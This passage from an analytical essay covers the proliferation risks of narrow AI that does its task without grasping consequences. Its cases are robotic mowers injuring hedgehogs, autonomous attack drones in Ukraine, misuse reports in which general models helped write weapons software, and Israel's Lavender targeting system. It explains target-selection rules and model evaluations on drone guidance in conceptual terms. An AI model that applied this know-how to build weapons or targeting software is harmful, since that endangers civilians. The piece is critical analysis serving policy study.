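# Proliferation risks of narrow AI that does its task without grasping the consequences

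## Narrow competence, missing understanding and proliferation

Narrow artificial intelligence, or narrow AI, is software built or trained for one task or a small family of tasks. Examples include chess programs, search rankers, and the software that drives a driverless car or steers a small drone into a vehicle. Such a system can outperform every human at its task without any internal representation of the consequences. The worry is that the spread of these systems is dangerous even if AI never surpasses humans across all tasks.

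Two large international surveys of AI safety exclude narrow AI, though neither bases this on a finding that narrow systems are safe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) covers only AI that can do many kinds of task. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) explicitly excludes narrow systems and gives self-driving cars as its example.

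### The terms

People can use a general AI model for many unrelated tasks. The usual example is a large language model, which learns to produce language from vast amounts of text. Superintelligence is a still hypothetical AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every domain. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the word in roughly that sense in 2014.

The boundary between narrow and general AI is unclear. Bengio and colleagues count AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, as general-purpose AI because researchers can adapt such models to related tasks like predicting how proteins interact. On the definition above it is narrow, since all those tasks belong to one small family. General models can also become parts of narrow systems. For example, Casper and colleagues want simulations to test whether general-purpose vision models could let many actors use and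 misuse autonomous drones. The law does little to clarify the boundary, as *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that few legal definitions capture generality, the property that separates the two classes.

Proliferation is the spread of a capability to more holders, by sale, copying, theft, capture or independent rebuilding. The word is familiar from nuclear policy, but the comparison is useful mainly for showing how AI differs. Fission needs rare materials and complex infrastructure, as *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) points out, while an AI model spreads cheaply once someone releases its weights, the numbers it learned in training. A technology is dual use if it serves both civilian and harmful or military ends. Uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI system than with the other means available. Managed access,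 one way to limit uplift, means giving a model or dataset only to vetted users.

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. A military decision-support system recommends an action, such as striking a particular target, and a person approves or rejects it. That person may approve too readily because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

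### A test for grasp of consequences

A system grasps consequences if it represents the effects of its actions beyond its task and its behaviour changes when those effects change. Since researchers can observe a machine's behaviour but not its understanding, one test is to change an effect outside the task, hold everything else fixed, and see whether the system acts differently.

The idea adapts a definition of agency from *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), in which an agent is a system that would change its policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water perfectly, but it is not an agent because it would not adapt to a wider pipe. A thermostat is not an agent either, because it would go on switching the heater as before if the heater were rewired to cool the room. But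 its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and its makers together as an agent. They treat most trained AI the same way, because training responds to consequences but the policy it produces is fixed.

Grasping consequences requires more than this, because the altered effect must lie outside the task. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) gives the example of robotic grippers that adjust when part of the gripper becomes less responsive. They adapt to a change in how well they grip, but this doesn't show whether they would stop before crushing someone's hand.

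Robotic lawn mowers are an example of failing the test. In *Wildlife Conservation at a Garden Level*, Rasmussen, Schrøder and colleagues (2021) drove 18 models at dead hedgehogs of four sizes in three positions, for a total of 216 trials. No mower, including those with cameras or ultrasonic sensors, changed course before touching a hedgehog. None detected the smallest juveniles, though some passed over them without visible damage because the animals lay below the blades. Mowers often turned away after nudging larger hedgehogs, and some models never injured one. Others cut deep, in one case partially decapitating the animal. In *Testing the Impact of Robotic Lawn Mowers on European Hedgehogs*, Rasmussen, Schrøder and colleagues (2023) ran new trials with 19 models and found that, with one exception, the mowers again had to touch the animal to detect it.

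The mowers that turned away from a hedgehog would have done the same for a flowerpot, because their sensors register obstruction, lift or tilt, not whether the obstacle can be hurt. Turning away is therefore not evidence that a mower understands the harm it could do.

The experiment is fair only if the system has access to the relevant information, since a person who could not learn about a changed effect would not react to it either. Passing also proves less than failing, because a manufacturer could add a rule to stop for hedgehogs, and the mower would then stop for hedgehogs but still run over toads.

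### Why the behaviour does not change

AI researchers usually give two reasons why a system may have harmful side effects, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) set out both. The first is that the system's objective may leave the effect out. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) notes that an objective covering only the task amounts to indifference about everything else. For example, a mower's task is to keep grass short and its safety rules cover general hazards, but neither mentions hedgehogs. The second reason is that the system's model of the world may be incomplete. Designers typically make sure that the model contains what the task needs, but it may omit many other details. *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (2021) explains that these gaps may lead the system to act in harmful ways.

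*Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* recommends changing a machine's surroundings rather than the machine itself. It cites Amazon, which covered skylights in its warehouses because glare interfered with the robots. Similarly, the owner of a robotic mower can keep it indoors at night.

The other reason is distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a system was trained or tested on and those in which it is used. Suppose a manufacturer does add hedgehogs to the objective, and trains a camera system on photographs of adult hedgehogs in daylight. Hedgehogs are nocturnal, and some owners run their mowers after sunset. The camera then picks up small, dark shapes unlike anything in the training photographs, and the mower may well keep driving. Such errors often give no sign that something is wrong, which makes them hard to catch beforehand. Rasmussen and colleagues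 ran their collision tests in daylight, so a mower could do well in them and still fail at night.

The two reasons need different fixes, because more training data helps with distribution shift but not with effects that the objective leaves out.

### Can a system be that good and that blind?

One might suspect that real skill brings understanding with it. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that for some agents it does. By a world model they mean an approximation of the transition probabilities of an environment: the chance P that a given action in one state leads to a given next state. Their agent receives goals made up of as many as n steps in sequence, and achieves each goal with at least (1 − δ) times the best possible probability, where δ is its failure rate. If n is greater than one, an observer can work out an estimate of every P from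 the agent's choices alone, with an error no larger than

√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

For a transition with a 50% chance and an agent with δ = 0.1, the estimate of that chance is off by at most about 0.11 if the agent can handle goals of 51 steps. If it can handle only two steps, the bound is 0.75, which is uninformative because an estimate of a 50% chance can't be off by more than 0.5. An agent that succeeds over long horizons must therefore have learned how its environment works.

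However, Richens and colleagues proved that an agent pursuing only immediate outcomes can be optimal at every one-step goal even when its choices reveal nothing about the transition probabilities, meaning how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. Many narrow systems do roughly this kind of work, such as labelling an image, scoring a transaction or flagging a signal. A system can be highly skilled at such a job without having any model of what happens afterwards.

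Longer horizons do not entirely remove the problem. Under the theorem, even a capable agent can miss very unlikely transitions, and accidents often involve such transitions. The theorem also assumes that the agent observes the whole environment, and it shows only that the information is present in the policy, not that the agent uses it. It does not cover effects that the designers left out of the description of the environment.

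### Where the worry comes from

In *Smart Machines Are Not a Threat to Humanity*, a viewpoint in the computing magazine Communications of the ACM, AI researcher Alan Bundy argues that fear of machines that are too smart distracts from the present threat of machines that are "too dumb". The problem is partly human, because people who see a program beat the best Go players assume it must be clever in other ways, as a human champion probably would be. They then rely on AI outside its competence, as when a diagnostic system recommends the wrong treatment for a disease it wasn't designed to cover.

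Bundy thought this was a danger to individuals, not to humanity, unless someone gave a dumb machine the autonomy to unleash weapons of mass destruction. He feared that the missile defence plans of the 1980s would do this. He also mentioned the 2010 flash crash, a sudden market collapse among automated traders. As remedies, he proposed systems that detect the limits of their competence and warn the user, explanations people can follow, and better verification methods.

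Bundy expected AI to stay a collection of narrow specialists for the foreseeable future, but general models have since made that forecast outdated. The point about misplaced trust still holds, because it depends on how people judge machines. But if the harm comes from people trusting a system too much, users might prevent it by trusting the system less, without any change to the machine.

In *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, the philosopher Susan Schneider (2024) calls a system a "savant" if it is far beyond humans in some respects and has serious deficits in others. Her savants are chatbots built on large language models, though writers sometimes borrow the term for narrow AI. She classes these chatbots as general intelligences and contrasts them with chess and Go programs, which excel in a single domain. Her observation that one system can combine extreme ability with serious incapacity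 also applies to narrow AI, as does her point that nobody should wait for AI to become humanlike before taking it seriously.

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) go further and reject ranking intelligence on a single scale. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are endless possible goals and environments and no neutral way to weight them, so equally plausible formulas could give the same system very different scores. Success at one task therefore does not justify conclusions about other tasks, which gives Bundy's warning a theoretical basis. By the same reasoning, an absurd error, such as mistaking a strawberry for a toy poodle, does not by itself show that a system lacks broad ability.

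Chilson and Schwitzgebel would also drop the categories of narrow AI and superintelligence, because they see no sharp break between narrow and general AI. This is a fair objection to treating the categories as successive stages, but a weaker one to defining narrow AI by the range of tasks a system can do. Borderline cases are to be expected under that definition, though a mower is clearly narrow.

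### Three claims and four questions

The thesis that narrow AI is a separate danger combines three claims, and any of them could fail while the others hold.

One claim is that narrow AI systems spread easily. They are easy to copy, and Bengio and colleagues note that nobody can recall openly released model weights. *Small models, big threats* (2026) reports that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters increasingly run on low-cost hardware and fall outside rules designed for models that use large amounts of computing power. But this evidence is about small models, and a small language model is still general. Many narrow systems also need sensors, vehicles or explosives, which can't be copied like files.

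A separate claim is that a system's failure to grasp consequences adds harm of its own. People who want to kill have always been able to do so with weapons that have no model of the world. A case supports this claim only if the harm would have been smaller had the system responded to the effect it ignored, with the same people pursuing the same aims.

The remaining claim is that the risk does not depend on superintelligence. A respectable counterargument is that generality is the real hazard. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a study of AI in policing, argues that narrow systems were comparatively open to inspection because their builders had to specify the task, the data and the measure of success, and that general AI removes this requirement. But one respondent to the expert survey *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) wrote that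 specialised AI, particularly biology models, poses "massive" chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks if it advances. This is one anonymous opinion from a study of 272 experts, and it needs supporting evidence.

Testing these claims in each case means asking what the system does, which consequences it cannot represent, how it spreads, and whether the harm came from its failure to grasp the consequences, from human intent or from both.

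The mower is easy to classify. It cuts grass, it cannot represent injury to an animal, and it spreads through ordinary retail, in a market that Rasmussen and colleagues expected to grow by more than 12 percent a year. People don't buy mowers to hurt hedgehogs, so the harm comes from the machine's lack of understanding, and owners contribute to it by running the machine at night. A weapon is harder to classify because its user does intend harm. Its classification depends on whether its lack of understanding hurt anyone the user did not mean to hurt.

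## AI-guided attack drones in the war in Ukraine

A one-way attack drone is a small aircraft that flies into its target and explodes. These drones now dominate the battlefield in Ukraine, and a person chooses the target for nearly all of them. Some pilots steer by live video over a radio link or a fibre-optic cable, while other crews enter coordinates before launch. In many newer models, the pilot picks a target on the screen and software guides the drone to it over the last few hundred metres, because jamming can cut the video just before impact.

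In a few drones, the software also picks the target, which makes them autonomous weapons. Both armies have practical reasons to want them, since drone pilots have become prime targets and a drone without a radio link gives the enemy no control signal to jam or trace.

### The strike of 6 July 2026

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine. The drone was a Molniya, a mass-produced fixed-wing drone that looks like a model aeroplane. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, reconstructed the attack for The New York Times from the accounts of Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the forensic team that examined the wreckage.

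Before launch, the operators programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station but left the exact point of impact to its recognition software. The software was most likely to select a propane tank, because the developers had trained it to recognise and strike them. The drone had no link to an operator, so nobody could correct its course or call off the attack.

The drone failed to clear an apartment building on its approach to the tanks, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. The blast killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student, and two men, whom The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) identifies as Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48.

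Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told Kramer that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians.

### What the wreckage showed

Meduza's *NYT* (2026), the Russian news outlet's summary of the newspaper's story, lists several findings that support the claim that the drones were autonomous. The drones carried cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. The one that killed the three civilians was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. Investigators found a Jetson Orin, a minicomputer that the American chip company Nvidia sells for a few hundred dollars, inside the Molniyas that struck the city. Its contents were unencrypted, so investigators could look at stored images of the terrain, which the drone could use to stay on course, and at code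 showing which types of object it was meant to recognise and attack.

None of these findings proves much on its own. A drone without an antenna may simply be flying to coordinates, and a minicomputer may be used only for navigation. The code does point to autonomous attack, but outsiders have to rely on Ukrainian officials for it, and their country is at war with Russia. Reporters from The New York Times saw debris from two other drones and photographed the modules inside. Nvidia confirmed that the photographs showed a Jetson Orin, but that doesn't show what software it ran.

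It is also unclear how much of the drone that killed three people survived. Meduza noted that the drone's wreckage does not appear in the newspaper's article. The Insider described the minicomputers as coming from other Russian drones, while Tom's Hardware reported that investigators had recovered a readable module from this attack too. Both reports could be right, since there were about six drones in the group.

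There is good evidence that Russia has been flying Molniya drones equipped to pick their own targets, and reasonable evidence that one of them killed the three civilians. It is an inference that this drone was targeting a propane tank, and its software may not have locked onto anything before the drone hit the wall. Bondar called the module "the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI, a more modest claim than those in some headlines.

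### How a camera image becomes a target

Developers train recognition software of this general kind by feeding a neural network thousands of images with the objects of interest labeled, and adjusting the network until its output matches the labels. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, told Kramer that developers had trained the Zaporizhzhia drone "in virtual reality", which presumably means on computer-generated scenes.

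In use, the network processes one camera image after another. It marks out regions that may contain an object and gives each region a score for each category, usually between 0 and 1. The score measures how closely the region resembles the training examples. If s(r, tank) is the score of region r for the category "tank", and m is a minimum that the developers have set, the simplest selection rule is

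target = the region r with the highest s(r, tank), provided that s(r, tank) ≥ m

Suppose the minimum score for selecting a target is 0.6. If an image contains a propane tank that scores 0.92 and a rounded skip that scores 0.55, the software selects the propane tank. If a woman is standing next to the propane tank, it still looks like a propane tank, so its score stays at about 0.92 and the software selects it again. The score may shift slightly because networks pick up some of an object's surroundings, but the shift doesn't depend on whether the woman would die.

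If she stood directly in front of the tank, the tank's score might fall below the minimum and the drone might search elsewhere. A parked van would have the same effect, just as a hedgehog and a flowerpot both make the robotic mower turn away.

Teaching the network to recognise people would not be enough to change this. It would then output a score of 0.92 for a tank and 0.97 for a person, but the rule above uses only the score for tanks. Somebody would have to choose to add a second rule that calls off the attack when people are close. The "person" category can also be used to target people, and in one Russian project described below, it was a type of target.

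A high score can also be wrong under distribution shift. For example, a water tank on a roof could score high if the training data included no water tanks.

International humanitarian law requires an attacker to distinguish military from civilian targets, weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage, and take precautions. In Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), the researcher Gerald Mako argues that these assessments need human judgement and not just fast data processing. The drone's rule for selecting targets includes none of these assessments. The people who launch the drone can at most make them in advance, for a place they can't see at the moment of impact.

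### Intent and missing grasp in the three deaths

The drone failed at its task when it crashed into a building instead of reaching the petrol station. Greater skill alone would not have made the attack safe, because a drone that flew better would have struck the propane tanks, and an explosion there could have killed as many people or more.

Understanding the consequences would have helped only if the drone had turned away because people were near. It is doubtful that its operators wanted that, since anyone who sends explosives to a petrol station in a city accepts that people may die there. Local air defence officials told Kramer that Russia had been aiming its autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia at civilian objects such as pumps and propane tanks, along with military recruitment centres, though the reason for the choice is unclear. Petrol stations were already a familiar target. In PBS's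 *Ukraine hit a Russian oil refinery for the second time*, regional authorities report that Russia attacked five of them in the Dnipropetrovsk region in a single night, killing a 43-year-old woman.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) takes a different view in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, arguing that it is hard to say who intended these deaths because the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". This is a real difficulty for a prosecutor, since international criminal law requires intent tied to a specific attack. The argument is weaker as an account of what caused the deaths, because the operators also selected a particular petrol station, and the danger to people around it was easy to foresee.

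Autonomy removed the last chance to stop the attack, since a pilot watching live video might have noticed people below and broken it off. Nobody knows whether this crew would have done so, and Russian airstrikes have killed thousands of Ukrainian civilians, nearly all without self-targeting software. A drone flying to set coordinates without seeing its target could also have hit the same wall.

Some experts argue instead that weapons should be required to carry AI, because a drone with a camera can at least check what it is about to hit, while an artillery shell cannot. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on what the software checks for. Software that checks only for propane tanks improves the attacker's aim without protecting the people standing beside the tanks.

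The deaths in Zaporizhzhia therefore came from both sources, but mostly from human intent. They show that a weapon with no representation of bystanders can kill bystanders, but not that it killed more of them than an ordinary drone in the same hands would have.

### The Ukrainian test near Bakhmut

Ukraine may have used a weapon of this kind two years earlier. In June 2026, at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who owns a Ukrainian drone company, revealed a battlefield trial, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*. Mako places the trial near Chasiv Yar, a contested town west of Bakhmut, around mid-2024. Ten quadcopters flew to the front line in what their makers called "Terminator mode", cut their communications link, searched for targets with onboard AI and attacked without a human choosing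 whom to strike. Castellanos-Jankiewicz reports that they killed at least two soldiers, and Toggweiler adds in *Ukraine* that they destroyed a truck.

The evidence is weaker than for Zaporizhzhia. It comes only from Kokhanovskyy, who has a commercial interest in the drones, and the Ukrainian government has not confirmed it. The drones sent back no video, so any count of the dead must come from another source. AvBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* notes that Kokhanovskyy said his company had not repeated the trial.

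Officially, Ukraine does not field systems that select and attack targets without human involvement. But Mykhailo Fedorov, until recently its defence minister, told The New York Times in July 2026 that Ukraine had tested a fully autonomous system. Meduza reports that such tests took place in Russian-annexed Crimea and knows of no deaths from them. Mako reports that Ukraine prohibits AI in the final stage of an attack, which is hard to reconcile with the many Ukrainian drones that automatically follow a target once a pilot has chosen it.

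Operators left more to the software near Bakhmut than in Zaporizhzhia. In Zaporizhzhia they chose a petrol station, and the software was to find one kind of object there. Near Bakhmut they chose an area, and almost anything in it was a target. "Everything it sees will be killed," Kokhanovskyy said. Software with such a broad instruction cannot represent that a soldier is surrendering or badly wounded, or that a resident has stayed behind in the ruins.

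Even so, the known victims near Bakhmut were the people the operators meant to kill. A person's choice of place protected everyone else, since few civilians remain on a front line. The drones would search a market in the same way if someone launched them over one. This is a proliferation risk because a buyer or thief would get the software without the judgement about where it is safe to use.

Mako also points out that a drone without a data link may leave no operator logs or video, which makes unlawful attacks harder to verify and easier to deny. The Zaporizhzhia investigators were lucky that some Russian drones failed to explode and that their minicomputers were unencrypted.

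It is unclear whether the trial near Bakhmut was the first of its kind. In 2021 a United Nations panel of experts reported that forces in Libya had used Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones against retreating fighters in 2020, and that the drones could attack without a data connection. The panel did not establish that the drones had selected targets on their own or killed anyone while doing so, and the manufacturer denied that they attacked without an operator's command.

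### A general AI model helps to build a narrow weapon

The software in such drones used to require a team of specialists, but general AI models can now write some of it. In September 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, an account of abuses it had shut down over the previous months. Six cases concerned conventional weapons: three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen.

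In one of the Russian cases, developers tried to build a swarm of small attack drones that would operate without human control. Anthropic judged them to be a small freelance team that did both civilian and military work, not a Russian state body. Of the nine accounts it linked to them, eight had been used only for ordinary freelance jobs. The team had ties to a regional university and said it had funding from the Russian defence ministry and two state technology funds, which Anthropic could not verify.

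The team wanted drones that would share information, keep working together when some of them failed, steer themselves to targets by camera and detonate. A small language model on board was meant to choose between attacking, observing and returning to base, and another component was meant to locate enemy drone pilots. The software could select targets, including people, and trigger the explosive without anyone's approval.

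To teach the system what to attack, the developers trained a classifier on footage of combat in Ukraine, with targets labeled "enemy" or "friendly" and Russian equipment counted as friendly. The system may well have been able to tell the two armies apart, but these labels left no obvious category for civilians. It would have had to classify a farmer's truck as enemy or friendly, or fail to detect it.

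The work began in mid-May 2026. By the time Anthropic banned the accounts, the team had run the software in simulation and loaded parts of it onto real circuit boards, but it was still far from having a working swarm. Ukraine says Russia began testing autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia in May, though no evidence connects the two projects.

It is hard to determine how much Claude contributed. Anthropic assesses uplift by speed, scale and depth. It placed the Russian work on a standard scale of technology readiness, which runs from a basic idea to a proven system. That scale measures the team's progress, but not how far the team would have got with other tools. Anthropic also found that the people in its weapons cases were writing software for hardware they already understood and had access to. Claude seems to have saved competent engineers time rather than turned beginners into weapons designers.

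Two of the Chinese cases fit this description. One user, probably connected to a defence manufacturer, had Claude draft a specification for a torpedo interception system and a technical proposal of more than 200 pages. Another, whom Anthropic assessed to be a defence researcher, built a suite of about 16 modules for jamming radar and suppressing air defences. The suite ranked targets by value and vulnerability, and partway through the project the user changed its default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. In two other cases, a Russian procurement manager looked for ways to buy restricted goods and a Chinese defence writer collected public information on American directed-energy weapons, but neither built weapons software.

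These cases support a literal reading of the claim that narrow AI would be dangerous even if superintelligence never came, because the models involved were already on sale in 2026 and the weapons cases did not involve Anthropic's strongest ones. But the swarm project was not a purely narrow danger, because a general model wrote much of the code and a small language model was to run on board. Anyone who wants to limit narrow weapons of this sort therefore has to consider general models too.

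General models are not necessary for building such drones, however. If Kokhanovskyy's account is accurate, his company had a drone that selected its own targets by mid-2024, when general models were much worse at programming. No one has reported that the developers of the Zaporizhzhia drone used a general model. Code that a model helped to write also runs without the model, so a company that bans a user's account can't take back the code the user already has.

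### Tests of models as weapons programmers

In Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, says that models a year earlier would not have been as good at optimising a drone or the software on a missile. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) describes the company's own experiments, which give an idea of how capable the models have become.

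In the main experiment, each model had to write software to guide a simulated drone into a vehicle 300 to 450 metres away. The researchers marked the vehicle in the first camera image, so the experiment tested the final approach, not the choice of target. A model could launch 12 times per trial and improve its code after each flight. Each model completed five trials in each of nine settings, for a total of 540 launches.

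| Model | Hits on a parked, brightly coloured car | Hits on the same car in motion | Hits across all nine settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 80% | 47% | 20% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 70% | 20% | 13% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 53% | 17% | 10% |
| Kimi K3 | 15% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5% | 0% | 0.7% |

The models performed far worse when the car no longer stood out. Only Opus 5 hit a vehicle in drab colours, on 8% of launches, and no model coped consistently with camouflage, evasive driving or decoys. Results were better in a second experiment, in which the drone dropped a dummy payload. Opus 5 and Mythos 5 landed nearly every drop within five metres of a stationary target. But when the target weaved in gusty wind, Opus 5 succeeded on 28% of flights and the next best model on 7%.

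Anthropic considers these results a lower bound, because the models worked without internet access or help from a human engineer. The simulation's graphics were much simpler than real terrain, which made recognition easier, but real drones often have better cameras. Anthropic did not measure uplift directly, so the experiments cannot show how much a given group would gain. They do suggest that the most attainable weapon is one that hits conspicuous, stationary targets, such as propane tanks at a petrol station.

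Kimi K3, a Chinese model, is a proliferation concern despite its lower scores because anyone can download its weights, so no company can cut off a user. It was well behind the best Claude models at guiding a drone to a target, but its drops landed within five metres of a slowly moving target in 53% of flights, compared with 76% for Opus 5. Anthropic expects the gap to close, which is plausible given progress in other fields, although the company sells competing closed models and favours stricter treatment of open ones.

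### How the drones spread

States and armed groups can acquire this capability in several ways, and the war offers evidence for most of them.

Russian drone makers can still buy the parts they need. Nvidia does not sell the Jetson Orin module in Russia, but the company told Kramer that it is widely available through resellers. It is a consumer product, popular with students and start-ups. Ukrainian military intelligence found the same module in a new Russian cruise missile, the S-71M Monokhrom. The module's markings dated it to March 2025, well after the West had tightened its export restrictions. According to Ukrainian figures cited by The Insider, about 60% of the foreign components in Russian weapons arrive through China. The module is hard to control because it has both civilian and military uses, such as helping a delivery robot avoid a kerb or steering a Molniya drone.

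An army that recovers its enemy's drones can in principle reuse their recognition software. Some of the drones that Russia sent to Zaporizhzhia failed to explode, and Ukrainian investigators read the contents of their minicomputers. Nobody has shown that Ukraine reused the software, and Ukraine has its own. But every drone that lands intact with its software unencrypted gives the other side a working copy.

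In another case from its September report, Anthropic described a Russian espionage group that used Claude to attack Ukrainian and European organisations. The group copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and stole the complete software development kit of a drone vision system. It then spent several days working out how the system was built, who supplied its parts and what the maker planned to release next. This is the clearest example of proliferation in the record, because a capability passed from one side of the war to the other through stolen software, without any drone changing hands.

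They can also write the code themselves with the help of a general model, as the freelance team tried to do. That route depends least on other people's mistakes, because nobody needs to leak, sell or lose anything.

Autonomous attack drones can spread through imitation between armies as well as through copied software. Mako argues that the first state to treat autonomous killing as normal will change what others expect, and that if one side fields swarms that attack without approval, the other will feel forced to automate its defences. A software update can add autonomy to drones an army already owns within a week, whereas the army's rules and procurement procedures assume equipment that stays the same for years. The tests by both Russia and Ukraine suggest that this process is under way, although neither side has been shown to use these drones on a large scale.

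### Armed groups and practical limits

The evidence on armed groups is much weaker. They can use drones, as the Islamic State did when it dropped grenades from small quadcopters during the battle for Mosul in 2016 and 2017. But people controlled those drones, and using software to select targets is a separate step.

The Yemeni case in Anthropic's report comes closest to being evidence. A cell in northern Yemen, an area largely controlled by the armed Houthi movement, used Claude in place of human software engineers. Anthropic did not say who the cell worked for. The cell was developing a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with a planned range of more than 2,000 kilometres, and a further family of missiles that included a hypersonic glider. It test-fired the guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong. By the time Anthropic closed the accounts,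 the cell had built simulation tools that no longer depended on Claude.

This shows that a group outside the major military powers sought and received some AI help with weapons software, but not that it obtained a working weapon, let alone one that selects its own targets. A rocket that steers to a fixed point does not need image recognition.

Jamming is one of several obstacles that make the step difficult. It encourages autonomy by making radio links unreliable, but it also disrupts satellite navigation, and a drone that gets lost won't get close enough to a target to recognise it. When Anthropic's researchers switched off the satellite signal on the final approach in a simulation, Opus 5 got within five metres of the destination on about a third of its flights, while Kimi K3 ended up more than a hundred metres away. Every model failed when it received a false signal that drifted slowly.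 The Molniyas' stored terrain images are one answer to this problem, but they require preparation for each area.

False detections are another obstacle. An army with many cheap drones can tolerate losing some to decoys and shadows, but a small group with a dozen can tolerate fewer such losses, if it cares what it hits. A group that wants to kill indiscriminately hardly needs accurate recognition. The software would let it attack from farther away, since no pilot has to stay nearby. The software's failure to grasp consequences matters least for such a group, because the victims would be people it meant to harm.

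A group also needs airframes, batteries, explosives and somewhere to test, and Anthropic expects shortages of materials and manufacturing equipment to remain an important constraint for now. Skill is the obstacle that general models are most likely to lower. But the people in Anthropic's weapons cases so far were already capable engineers, and the best documented autonomous attack on civilians came from a state with a large drone industry, and even then the drone hit a wall.

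## Software that recommends bombing targets

A decision-support system leaves an officer able to call off a strike, which nobody could do with the drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia. How much this protects anyone depends on what the officer does before approving a recommendation. The best documented use of these systems is in Israel's war in Gaza, which began after the armed group Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023.

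Two Israeli systems have drawn most of the attention. Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, suggests buildings as targets, and Lavender deals with people. Most public knowledge of Lavender comes from +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI targeting during the war. The Israeli military disputes much of their account, including the claim that Lavender predicts who is a militant.

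### From data to a list of names

According to the officers, Lavender used data from mass surveillance of most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. Its developers trained it on information about known members of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. The software learned which features those people shared, looked for the same features in everyone else, and rated almost every resident from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant.

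+972 Magazine does not list the features that Lavender used, but it cites a book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, that describes a similar machine. The book's examples of features include sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. If Lavender relied on features like these, the war would have caused distribution shift, since people who flee bombing change addresses and lend each other phones.

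Someone has to choose a threshold rating, and everyone who scores above it goes on the target list. The officers said that they lowered the threshold on days with too few targets, and that the list peaked at 37,000 people. After an officer approved a name, tracking software called "Where's Daddy?" sent an alert when the man entered his family's home, and the air force could then bomb the house.

Gospel does a similar job for buildings. *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing* (Israel Defense Forces, 2024) describes it as a tool that combines large datasets and suggests which physical objects an analyst should examine. An earlier +972 investigation, which The Conversation summarises, reported that it generated targets "almost automatically".

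### How a small error rate fills a long list

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff reportedly checked a random sample of several hundred of Lavender's targets by hand and judged 90% of them correct. The army then let officers adopt the lists without examining the evidence behind each name. If 10% of 37,000 names were wrong, 3,700 people were on the list by mistake. Nobody has published how many people on the list the army attacked, so this figure is not a count of deaths.

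The true number could also be much higher, because the error rate depends on the threshold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a territory has a million adults, of whom 20,000 are militants and 980,000 are civilians. Let h be the share of militants who score above the threshold and f the share of civilians who do. Then

share of wrong names = 980,000f / (980,000f + 20,000h)

| Threshold | Militants on the list | Civilians on the list | Share of wrong names |
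|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10,000 (h = 50%) | 980 (f = 0.1%) | 9% |
| 80 | 14,000 (h = 70%) | 4,900 (f = 0.5%) | 26% |
| 70 | 17,000 (h = 85%) | 19,600 (f = 2%) | 54% |

At a threshold of 70, the software correctly excludes 98% of civilians, but civilians still make up more than half of the list because they outnumber militants 49 to 1 in the population. Lowering the threshold from 80 to 70 adds 3,000 militants and 14,700 civilians, so more than four in five of the new names are civilians.

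An error rate measured at one threshold cannot be assumed to hold for a list made at a lower one. +972 Magazine does not report which threshold the sample came from. One officer, whom it calls B., said that looser settings added police officers and civil defence workers to the list.

It is also unclear what the staff counted as correct. The article first says they checked whether targets were affiliated with Hamas, and later says they checked whether targets belonged to its military wing. The difference matters because Hamas also ran Gaza's government. A source who worked with the data science team said the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry. If the staff used an equally loose definition, they would have counted some civilians as correct targets.

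### The officers' account and the military's reply

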